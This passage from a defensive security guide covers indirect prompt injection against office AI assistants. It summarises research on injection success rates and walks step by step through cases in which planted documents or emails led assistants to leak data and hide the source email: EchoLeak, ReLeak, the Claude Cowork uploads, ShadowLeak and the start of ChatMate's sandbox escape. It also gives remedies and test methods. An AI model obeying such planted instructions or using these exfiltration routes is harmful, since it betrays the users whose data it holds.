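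All six models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the open models are small and from the same period or earlier. Their rates are weak evidence about a current assistant, but the method is still useful, because a model that resists every obvious attack may not have been tested against a well-worded one.

### Why the wording matters so much

Ye and colleagues suspect that models recognise familiar attacks without tracking where text came from. Such a model could score well on a test of familiar attacks and still obey a new one.

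To test this idea, the researchers designed an attack that should work only if a model mistakes the source of the text. To a planted command, they added forged reasoning that imitated how a model works through a problem. The target was an agent that could run commands and had a local file of secrets. It was asked to summarise a web page, and the attack succeeded if it uploaded the file to an outside server. The ordinary planted command worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, where it worked 26% of the time. With the forged reasoning, it worked 56–70% of the time on every model.

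Two further checks suggest that the style mattered more than the argument. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rephrased the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Both checks used harmful requests typed into a chat, so they support the explanation but don't measure attacks through documents.

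The evidence on documents comes mainly from the 1,000 attempts mentioned earlier, in which success ranged from 2% to 70%. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command inside 212 different templates, many of which attributed it to a particular source. The agent obeyed more often when the model's internal activity on the command more closely resembled its activity on genuine user text, even among templates that all attributed the command to the user. In a separate test with 200 real conversations, the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool output, but the messages still registered as user text with 76–88% probability.

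This is good evidence that confusion about the source contributes to the problem, but it may not be the only cause. The researchers took these internal measurements on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside the large developers can repeat them on a closed model. The explanation also fits *The Framing Gap*, where GPT-4o's caution depended more on the page's vocabulary than on the confidentiality rule. It gives testers a reason to distrust a fixed list of well-known attacks, since a model may have learned to recognise those attacks.

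### Documents that change a decision

Data theft is the easiest result to score, but a dishonest supplier may only want the assistant to change its recommendation. Niu and colleagues included 100 tasks in which the user asks an agent to read a file or email containing a planted instruction. The instruction tries to change a recorded decision, the action to take, a detail of that action, the condition that determines what happens next, or the limits of the task. In one kind of failure, the document records a rejection but the agent reports an acceptance. An attack counts as successful if the agent's output or the files it writes match the attacker's goal.

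The tasks were run on five models and three platforms, including NemoClaw, which adds some separation between the agent's main process and its tools, and SeClaw, which has a wider set of defences.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |

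These rates are far higher than those developers publish, partly because the planted instructions are harder to resist. The user has asked the agent to act on the document, and the planted text concerns the same decision, so it doesn't need to look like theft. Every task also assumes that the agent reads the document, whereas an attacker who relies on retrieval must first get the agent to find it.

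The platform mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 61% on OpenClaw to 26% on SeClaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to SeClaw's structured tool calls, whose required fields the model fills with real credentials. This explanation fits leaked passwords better than altered decisions. With 100 tasks in each cell, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, including Opus 4.6's change from 17% to 23%. A company that changes either the model or the platform needs to rerun its tests.

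### Results for recent commercial models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's automated test of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also includes less reassuring results from an outside test by Gray Swan, a firm that sells AI security testing. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

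The internal test may overstate Astra's resistance. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to run the test, so the attacks may resemble ones from training. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks are more independent because they came from competitions in the first half of 2026, but nobody had adapted them to Astra. Another OpenAI test exposed an agent to a simulated message board full of instructions to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

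TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the other GPT-5.6 models, compared with 3.77% on Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious request, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. A vendor's "prompt injection" figure could therefore look excellent because it mostly measures direct attacks rather than attacks through documents, so a buyer should ask which kind it covers.

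Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are among the best. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's browser agent. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models. The table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that section 5.2 of the November card for those two models covers prompt injection in agents. That section is worth reading for any buyer who plans to rely on the July numbers.

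Outside tests give rates only for older versions of Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates ranged from 49% to 71% in the study by Niu and colleagues. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates as high as 92% for a group that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Neither result is a reasonable estimate for the Gemini models Google sells now.

It is tempting to put all these figures in one ranking, but they count different things:

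| Model and test | What the percentage counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated test | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's browser agent | Successes in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | Share of 100 document tasks | 58% |

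Ranking the first and last rows against each other would be unfair, because the first tests a polished defence against an automated attacker and the last tests whether an agent believes a document it was told to act on. Even the two Gray Swan rows are comparable only if the test used the same attacks and safeguards for both models. OpenAI says its figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. A fair ranking would require running every model on the same tasks, with the same attacks, tools, number of attempts and definition of success.

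### What a result of zero means

Suppose that a tester runs 100 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

An assistant that obeys 3% of the time would still pass the whole test about once in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on how often the assistant obeys. The limit is about 6% for Rahman and Kim's 48 trials on ChatGPT, 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, and 1% for 300 trials. Rahman and Kim report 7.4% for the ChatGPT trials because they used a more conservative formula.

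The shortcut assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks a company will face. Repeating one document meets neither condition. In the Claude Code evaluation described earlier, none of 720 attempts succeeded, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But those attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tended to fail for the same reason, the test would be closer to 72 independent trials, with a limit of about 4%. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new wordings and documents than from repeats.

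Detecting a small improvement takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the obedience rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 2,300 independent trials before the change and as many after it. With 100 trials before and 100 after, the two rates would probably look the same.

A persistent attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, as the first section showed. In published tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. In a different test of Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat,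 a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would make a breach almost certain by the 200th, but the actual rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The formula overestimates the success rate because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one task in ten is vulnerable, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attack never works on the other nine. The average rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the vulnerable one and failed on the rest, so the overall rate is about 10%, far below the 63% that the formula gives. But a company that mainly uses the assistant for the vulnerable task faces a much higher risk than the overall rate, which is a reason to report each task separately.

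Attackers can also do better than they would if their attempts were independent. Someone who studies each failure and revises the document may do much better on the tenth attempt than on the first, as researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences have found. No formula based on the first attempt can predict that improvement. For the purchasing assistant, the tester should measure success after one, ten and 100 attempts, and let the person writing the documents see what the assistant did each time.

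## Tracing the routes by which data can leave

A reviewer can list the routes by which data can leave, test each one and ask the vendor to close it, because these routes are features of the application. How often an assistant obeys a planted instruction, by contrast, can change with every new model or wording. Johann Rehberger argues in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, that outside communication is the only part of the lethal trifecta that a vendor can realistically restrict in an office assistant.

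In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of the steps was to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only limits on outgoing traffic and on the files Claude could access would have stopped it. Because the prompt came from the user, the test doesn't show how often an injected document would succeed, but it is still a reason to block the routes by which data can leave, even when a model resists injected documents well.

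### What a request gives away

Most of the thefts in this section work because a program has to send an address to a server to load anything from the web, and the server's owner can log that address. After the server's name, the address has a path and optional parameters, where the sender can write almost anything. If the purchasing assistant requests an image from an outsider's server and the address includes "48317.26", the outsider gets the price even if the image doesn't exist. Nearly all browsers and servers accept addresses of 2,000 characters, which is enough for dozens of suppliers' names and prices.

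The reviewer needs to know whether the request comes from the employee's computer, the vendor's servers, a messaging company's servers, or the code sandbox. A request from the employee's computer is subject to the browser's rules and usually passes through the company's network, so the company may be able to block it or find it in a log. The company normally doesn't see requests from the other three.

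A tester can check whether data can leave by a particular route without planting an instruction in a document. The tester sets up a web server that records every request, then openly asks the assistant to display an image from that server whose address contains an invented price. The same method works for links, generated files, emails and code. If each address also contains a different marker word, the server's log shows which routes carried the price, when, and from which machine.

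A refusal doesn't prove that the route is closed. Some products also treat an address differently depending on whether the user typed it or the assistant assembled it, so the tester should try both. The tester should also put the server's address in an uploaded document, as an attacker would.

### Images and links in the reply

Chat assistants usually write their replies in Markdown, a notation for adding headings, links and images to plain text. The chat page converts the Markdown to HTML for display. The browser then requests any image in the reply immediately, whereas it opens a link only when the user clicks, so an assistant can leak data just by answering.

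Rehberger reported this flaw in Bing Chat in 2023, and Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it. Embrace The Red lists Claude, Google's Bard (now Gemini), GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT among the products that later needed similar fixes.

One defence is a filter that removes outside links and images from the reply before the page displays it. Another is a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with the page. Each rule names a type of resource, such as images, fonts or scripts, and the sites the page may load it from. A default rule can cover types that have no rule of their own. If a reply includes an image from a site the policy doesn't allow, the browser doesn't send the request, so the outsider's server receives nothing.

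The browser enforces a content security policy (CSP) regardless of what the model writes, which makes a CSP far more dependable than telling the model not to leak data. But a CSP generally doesn't stop a user from clicking a link to another site. It also can't control what a permitted site does with a request, and EchoLeak relied on that.

### EchoLeak

Security researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot identified as CVE-2025-32711 (Willison, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they got past one defence after another, starting with a version of the attack that needed a click.

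The attack could begin only after Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. An ordinary email covers one subject, so Copilot is likely to retrieve it only for questions on that subject. An attacker could study the target and guess what they will ask, but Ravia's team expected this to work rather poorly. The team considered sending many emails on different subjects, then settled on one very long email divided into sections. Each section was presented as a complete guide to some office matter, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. If the search software splits emails into passages, every section gets its own vector and can match a different set of questions.

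To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a single-subject email matches 1% of an employee's questions and the long one matches 5%. Over 20 independent questions, the chance that Copilot retrieves the attacker's email at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for the short email and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for the long one. The attacker can wait, because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual.

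Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked and only assumed that it compared vectors. The long email was cruder than the optimised text that Chang and colleagues later tested, but the attacker didn't have to choose a question or know the embedding model.

In the finished attack, the data left in seven steps:

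1. The attacker sent the email from an outside address. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let it through because it read like guidance for the employee and never mentioned an AI.
2. The employee asked Copilot about an ordinary work matter, and Copilot retrieved a section of the email along with the company's own documents.
3. The planted text told Copilot to choose the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image.
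4. Copilot put the image in its reply. A filter should have removed it, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown notation for links and images, and the planted text called for a less common one that the page also displayed.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Copilot's CSP would have blocked the attacker's own server, so the address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on the permitted list.
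6. That service fetched whatever address the request gave it, and the request gave it the attacker's server, with the secret in the path.
7. The attacker read the secret in the server's log.

The team had first found a SharePoint service that would also fetch outside addresses, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams service didn't require an invitation. The planted text also included an instruction for Copilot not to refer to the email, so the answer gave the employee no reason to look at it.

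The attack could take only what was already in the context window, including the chat history and the documents retrieved for the user's question. An employee who asked about leave would probably have exposed personnel documents, and one who asked about suppliers would have exposed prices. Some later attacks made the assistant search for what the attacker wanted.

Ravia writes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Aim sold a product for detecting such attacks, so it had an interest in showing that Microsoft's protections were inadequate. But its account names each protection and explains how it failed. The team knew of no affected customers.

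Two of the failures have fairly clear remedies. The filter looked for patterns in the Markdown text, which can express the same image in several ways. It is better to remove outside images after the page converts the reply to HTML, because every version then becomes the same kind of element. The CSP should also exclude any service that fetches addresses for other people. A policy can permit individual paths on a site, which helps when one part of a domain serves icons and another fetches any address it receives.

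A reviewer can use the browser's developer tools to read the policy in the chat page's response headers. For each permitted site, the reviewer should check whether the site can fetch an outside address and whether an outsider can store files on it. Copilot's list in 2025 allowed images from any address ending in sharepoint.com, and any organisation that pays for SharePoint gets such an address.

### Fonts and other parts of a page

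Rehberger found another route in late 2025, when he noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside the chat. The preview removed image tags from the HTML that Copilot wrote, but a web page can load outside resources in many other ways, and he got Copilot to list as many as it could. For example, a style sheet can set a background picture, which the browser requests just as it would an ordinary image.

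The CSP still restricted where those pictures could come from. Embrace The Red reports that the restrictions differed between Copilot's chat page, SharePoint Online and Excel Online, because each site sent its own policy. Some policies listed test systems, customer-controlled addresses on an old Microsoft hosting service, and entries that seemed to contain employees' usernames. Rehberger was planning to map these differences but found he didn't need to, because the rule for fonts was looser than the rule for images and the browser would load a font from his own server.

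In his demonstration, a colleague shares an injected Word document and the user types only a greeting to Copilot. The planted text makes Copilot search the mailbox for a particular email, then write a web page whose font address contains the email's text. The page's preview normally stayed hidden until the user selected it, but the planted text could also make Copilot open it. Versions of the attack worked in Word on the desktop, Word Online and Excel. Microsoft designated the flaw CVE-2026-24299 and had fixed it by March 2026.

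A preview of HTML written by an assistant should run in an isolated frame with its own policy that blocks all outside resources. Developers can do this by setting the default rule to allow nothing and adding back only what the preview needs. A reviewer should ask the assistant for a page that loads a picture, a font, a style sheet and a video from the test server. The reviewer should repeat the request in every application where the assistant appears, because a good result in the web chat is little evidence that the preview in Excel also blocks these resources.

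Rehberger also recommends a control that doesn't depend on the CSP, which is to let an assistant automatically load only addresses that already appear in a public search index. Google and OpenAI have described systems that do this. An address containing a company's private prices won't be in the index, so the assistant won't load it automatically. Some data can still escape, because the choice of page conveys information. If an attacker has 1,000 indexed pages and the assistant loads three of them in a chosen order, it can signal any of about a billion values, which is enough for a seven-digit price. Stealing a whole mailbox this way would be slow, and a burst of strange page loads is easier to notice than a single image.

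### Microsoft's own services and the ReLeak attacks

EchoLeak's request went through Teams because the browser trusted Microsoft's servers. In December 2026, the same researchers, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as zero-click successors to EchoLeak. All three started with an email that the employee never had to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, with access to whatever the employee could open.

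*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-124115, in which Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image and the employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The request went to Microsoft's Bing search service, whose servers passed the data on to an outside site. Antipov notes that an earlier attack, SearchLeak, used a similar channel but needed at least one click from the user. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) had reported in June that the click was enough to steal emails, meeting details and multi-factor authentication codes.

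This was EchoLeak's method with Bing in place of Teams. Blocking only the service named in each report leaves any other services that fetch outside addresses on the permitted list, so the vendor needs to search the whole list for them. Any it can't remove should fetch only addresses that the application approved before the model wrote its reply.

The planted text made Copilot put a link containing confidential data in a file it generated. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data left when Microsoft's background processing accessed the file. This flaw is CVE-2026-124132.

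In Cato's tests, as Antipov reports them, the servers sent the data between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Neither a CSP on the chat page nor closing the chat could have prevented this, because the employee's browser did not send the request. The vendor can close the route by removing outside addresses from generated files before saving them, or by stopping its background services from contacting outside sites.

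Copilot's code interpreter runs Python programs in a sandbox, and Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic. The researchers used a flaw, CVE-2026-78501, to break that isolation and send data directly to an outside server. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had already described a sandbox escape that began with a malicious document. Antipov adds that agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaws affected them.

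A sandbox can leak more data than an image address because a program can send whole files. It also gives the attacker a choice of methods. For instance, a sandbox that blocks web connections may still look up domain names, and the name in the query can carry data to the domain owner's server. A reviewer should have the assistant run a harmless program that tries both a web request and a name lookup, and should then check the receiving server, because an error message in the chat doesn't prove that no data left.

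ReLeak is poor evidence of how often such an attack would work, because Cato sells protection against these attacks and the accounts by Antipov and Faisal give no success rates. Microsoft's fixes are better evidence that the routes existed. All three fixes were in place by mid-November, and customers did not have to install anything. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Antipov reports that the researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, and Copilot regularly gains new functions, so a company should repeat its exit tests whenever the vendor adds a function that displays, saves or runs something. The tester should generate one file of each type, leave them unopened and keep checking the server's log for at least an hour, since other processing may be slower than in Cato's tests.

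### Link previews in chat

Messaging apps can also send the request. When someone posts a link in a team chat, the app's server often visits the page to create a preview. If an assistant posts a link containing confidential data, this visit sends the data to the linked site before anyone clicks. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that this worked in PromptArmor's tests with Microsoft Teams running Copilot Studio agents and with Slack running certain bots.

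Whether data leaks depends on both the assistant and the chat app, so an assistant that is safe in one app may leak data in another. The simplest remedy is to turn off link previews for the assistant's messages. Developers can also remove outside links from those messages, which still protects users if an administrator later turns previews back on.

### Uploads through a permitted service

Developers often give a code sandbox limited network access so that programs can download software packages. They list the permitted destinations in an allowlist and block everything else. In October 2025, the allowlist for Claude's default setting, "Package managers only", included well-known sources of software packages and api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services.

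Anyone with an Anthropic account can store files through that address. Each file goes to the account whose API key, a secret string, is included in the upload request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains how Rehberger used this to extract a victim's data. The victim asked Claude to summarise an injected document that also contained Rehberger's API key. Claude copied the victim's last conversation into a file in its sandbox, then ran a short program that used the key to upload the file to Rehberger's account.

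Files could be up to 30 MB, according to Anthropic's documentation. An attacker would need about 15,000 image addresses of 2,000 characters each to send the same amount of data. Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because the visible API key looked suspicious. He eventually found a version that worked. He suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

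Anthropic hadn't made that change when it released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same route there:

1. The user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploaded a Word document that claimed to be a skill for real-estate work and contained hidden text.
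3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the files with that skill.
4. Cowork followed the hidden text and uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's account, without asking for approval.
5. The attacker could then open a chat with Claude and question it about the document, which contained financial details and parts of Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor used Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, a developer gave Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, a malicious integration guide, and it also uploaded customer records. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either result took.

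Anthropic later explained that its control had failed because the software that checked outgoing traffic, working as designed, let the request through to a permitted address. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function the destination offers, which in this case included uploading files to a stranger's account.

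To fix the problem, Anthropic put a proxy (a program that relays and inspects traffic) inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't easily make the same check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something.

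This fix covers one destination, but code-hosting sites and package registries also accept uploads from anyone with an account. Rehberger suspected in October 2025 that other sites on Claude's list could be used to send data out. A reviewer should check whether each permitted site accepts data and whether an outsider could read that data afterwards. If the sandbox only needs to install packages, a read-only internal copy of the registry is safer.

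An allowlist for the sandbox may also leave the assistant's other tools unrestricted. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch functions bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who has approved a short list of domains could easily assume that the list covers every tool.

### Atlassian Rovo's URL-fetching tool

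Rovo is the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, from August 2026, describes an attack in which the user uploads an injected guide and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should. It then adds what it found to the address of the attacker's website and opens that address with a tool for reading web pages.

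The attack also worked when the organisation had turned off web search. PromptArmor explains that the setting removed the search function but left the tool for opening results. Nothing checked whether Rovo had assembled the address itself. A user who returned to the chat later saw suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the request.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the user still has to give Rovo the injected file and make a request, although the data can then leave without separate approval. It also notes that nobody else had reproduced the result with web search turned off. On August 8, three days after PromptArmor published, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. In its description of the setting, Atlassian doesn't say whether it covers an address that the assistant composes and opens by itself.

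Until Atlassian answers that question, a customer shouldn't count on the web search setting to stop a leak. Administrators can block Rovo for particular apps, and on some Enterprise plans for particular groups of users. But if a site runs several apps from the Jira family, search and chat stay available as long as any of them still has Rovo. An administrator who blocks one app could wrongly think that search and chat are off.

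The proper remedy is to restrict which addresses the tool can open. It could open an address only if the user typed it or the exact address appeared in search results, and it should refuse any address that the assistant has altered or assembled. It shouldn't open an address merely because it appeared in an uploaded file, since an attacker might have written the file.

PromptArmor also noticed that Rovo displays Markdown images, but did not demonstrate a full attack through them. Researchers at Varonis extracted data through an image address using a separate flaw, which Atlassian fixed in July 2026. Their attack began when the victim clicked a link that loaded a malicious prompt into Rovo. A reviewer who tested only the web tool would have missed this route.

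### AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak

Two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025 stole data through connectors to email or file storage. In one, the user's browser sent the request that carried the data out, while in the other, OpenAI's servers sent it.

Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents, presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on several products, at the Black Hat conference in August. In the ChatGPT version, by Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, the victim had connected a Google Drive account and asked ChatGPT to summarise an injected document. ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in the document to search the drive for API keys and write them into the address of an image. When ChatGPT displayed its reply, the victim's browser requested the image, which sent the keys to the attacker.

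OpenAI already checked image addresses for safety before displaying them. The researchers used an address in Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which the check accepted because Azure is a reputable service. But anyone, including an attacker, can rent storage there and log the requests it receives.

Radware, another security company, disclosed ShadowLeak the following month. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The victim had connected a Gmail account and asked the agent to research the day's emails. One email contained injected instructions to take personal details from other messages, encode them and open a web address containing the result. The agent followed the instructions and opened the address with its browsing tool, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

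A company would have had a much better chance of noticing AgentFlayer than ShadowLeak. AgentFlayer's request left from the employee's computer, so it could appear in the browser's developer tools and the company's web logs, although an image from Azure would not have looked strange there. During ShadowLeak, the company's network carried only the employee's usual encrypted connection to ChatGPT. ShadowLeak didn't need an image in the reply, so neither a CSP nor a filter on displayed images would have helped.

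OpenAI fixed both flaws. If data leaks from the vendor's servers, a customer can disconnect the mailbox or turn off the agent, but only the vendor can restrict the tool itself. The vendor can also apply one rule to every customer, because all the requests pass through its systems. A buyer should ask whether the assistant's web tools run on the vendor's servers, which addresses they can open, and whether administrators can see a log of those addresses.

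### Messages and shared records

Asking for approval before an assistant emails a stranger is an obvious precaution, but a message to the user's own inbox can also leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send such messages without approval, and Willison (2026) explains how data could escape through them. A message could contain images from outside sites, with the data written into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the images and sent the data to those sites.

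OneDrive increased the amount of data an attacker could take. It can create download links that work without a sign-in, and a planted instruction could have leaked one of those links in an image address. The attacker could then have used the link to download the entire file, so the length limit on an address would have done little to protect long documents.

Some data can leave without any web request to the attacker. In Miggo Security's attack on Gemini, the assistant wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' calendar settings. An assistant can also leak data through a comment on a customer's ticket or a file in a shared folder. The test server won't detect these leaks, so a reviewer has to list every place where the assistant can write and check who can read each one. The inventory's list of entry points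 is a good place to start, since an outsider who can write to a folder or ticket can often read it too.

For the purchasing assistant, the routes by which data can leave would include any folder shared with suppliers. The assistant should need approval to write there, and the approval request should show the text it would write and who will be able to read it. An employee who sees only "Update file?" cannot tell that the update contains rival suppliers' prices.

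Most of the remedies below are changes that only the vendor can make. Where the vendor hasn't made one, the customer's main alternative is to turn off the function.

| Exit route | Where the request comes from | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | User's browser, then Teams or Bing | EchoLeak; ReLeak | Remove outside images after conversion to HTML; permit no service that fetches arbitrary addresses |
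| Image on a rented storage site | User's browser | AgentFlayer | Approve exact addresses instead of whole hosting services |
| Font or style in an HTML preview | User's browser | CVE-2026-24299 | Use an isolated frame that loads nothing from outside |
| Link in a generated file | Vendor's background services | ReLeak | Remove outside addresses before saving; block outside requests during processing |
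| Link preview | Messaging app's servers | Teams and Slack bots | Turn off previews for the assistant's messages |
| Code sandbox with no permitted network access | Code sandbox | ReLeak | Block web traffic and name lookups from outside the sandbox |
| Upload to a permitted service | Code sandbox | Claude; Claude Cowork | Accept only the session's own token; use package sources that don't take uploads |
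| Web-reading tool | Vendor's servers | Rovo; ShadowLeak | Refuse addresses that the assistant has assembled |
| Email to the user | User's mail program | Copilot Cowork | Require approval and block outside images |
| Calendar event, ticket or shared file | No request to the attacker | Gemini calendar attack | Require approval that shows the text and its readers |

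## Checking whether an attacker can steer a live session

Most of the attacks in the previous section ended after one theft. An attacker who can also send new requests into the session has much more control, because they can base each request on the previous answer. This second degree of session takeover needs a channel that carries text both ways.

In the purchasing department, a planted instruction to find rival suppliers' quotes may fail if the company files them under a project name the outsider doesn't know. With a two-way channel, the outsider could ask which projects are open, then request the quotes for the right one, then ask what the company is prepared to pay. Only the first instruction has to be in the PDF, so an investigator could not later tell from the PDF what the outsider took.

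### What a reviewer should look for

Once a planted instruction has worked, an attacker can steer the session if four conditions hold:

1. New text from the attacker can reach the context window while the session is running.
2. The assistant treats that text as an instruction. The injected document can prepare for this by telling the assistant to obey whatever arrives from a certain place.
3. The assistant's answers can reach the attacker.
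4. The exchange can repeat without any unusual action by the user.

Every exit route meets the third condition, but many fail the first. When a browser loads an image from an attacker's server, the attacker can choose which picture to send back, but the picture never reaches the model. The attacker could therefore use EchoLeak's image address to get a secret out, but not to send the model a second request.

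| Exit route | Can the attacker send a new request back through it? |
|---|---|
| Image, font or link preview | No, because the reply goes to a browser or a messaging server |
| Web-reading tool | Yes, because the page's text enters the context window |
| Code sandbox that can reach the outside | Yes, if the model reads what the program prints |
| Email | Yes, when the assistant next reads the mailbox |
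| Shared folder, ticket or calendar event | Yes, if the attacker can write there and the assistant reads it again |

Email and shared records are usually slow channels, because the attacker has to wait for the user to ask another question. But if a scheduled task makes the assistant check the mailbox every hour, the attacker could have one exchange an hour even when no user is present.

The assistant also has to keep following the attacker's requests. Suppose it follows each new request with probability *q*, independently of the others, and follows no more after its first refusal. The attacker can then expect *q*/(1 − *q*) successful requests, which is nine if *q* is 90% and one if *q* is 50%. If the product allows at most *n* requests, the expected number is *q*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*). At 90%, that is about 5.9 with a limit of ten requests and 3.7 with a limit of five. Real requests aren't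 independent, since an assistant that has followed three may be more likely to follow a fourth. A tester should therefore run whole exchanges instead of calculating from a single-request rate.

A tester can check the channel without planting an instruction. The test server returns a page containing a random word, and the tester openly asks the assistant to read the page and then open a second address that includes the word. If the word reaches the server, text has travelled both ways through the same tool. The tester should repeat this with a program in the code sandbox and count how many such steps the assistant takes after a single message. To find out whether the assistant also obeys instructions from the server, the tester can then put a harmless one on the page, such as an instruction to end the summary with a particular word.

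### ChatMate

ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest published case of a document giving a person live control of an office assistant. It relied on the flaw CVE-2026-32193. Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company, presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 and described it in a four-part series.

In Lahav's scenario, an employee called John receives a long form from a company with which he is about to sign a contract. He doesn't want to fill it in, so he gives it to Copilot. The Word file looks like routine business, but a white rectangle covers some further instructions. The attack then proceeds as follows:

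1. John uploads the file, and Copilot reads the hidden instructions along with the form.
2. Copilot runs the attacker's program in its code sandbox. It normally refuses code that seems to be examining its surroundings, but Lahav disguised the program as something harmless.
3. The program breaks out by exploiting flaws in the sandbox and in the cloud service beneath it, and takes control of the server that hosts the sandbox.
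4. The server, unlike the sandbox, can reach the internet, so it connects to the attacker's computer.
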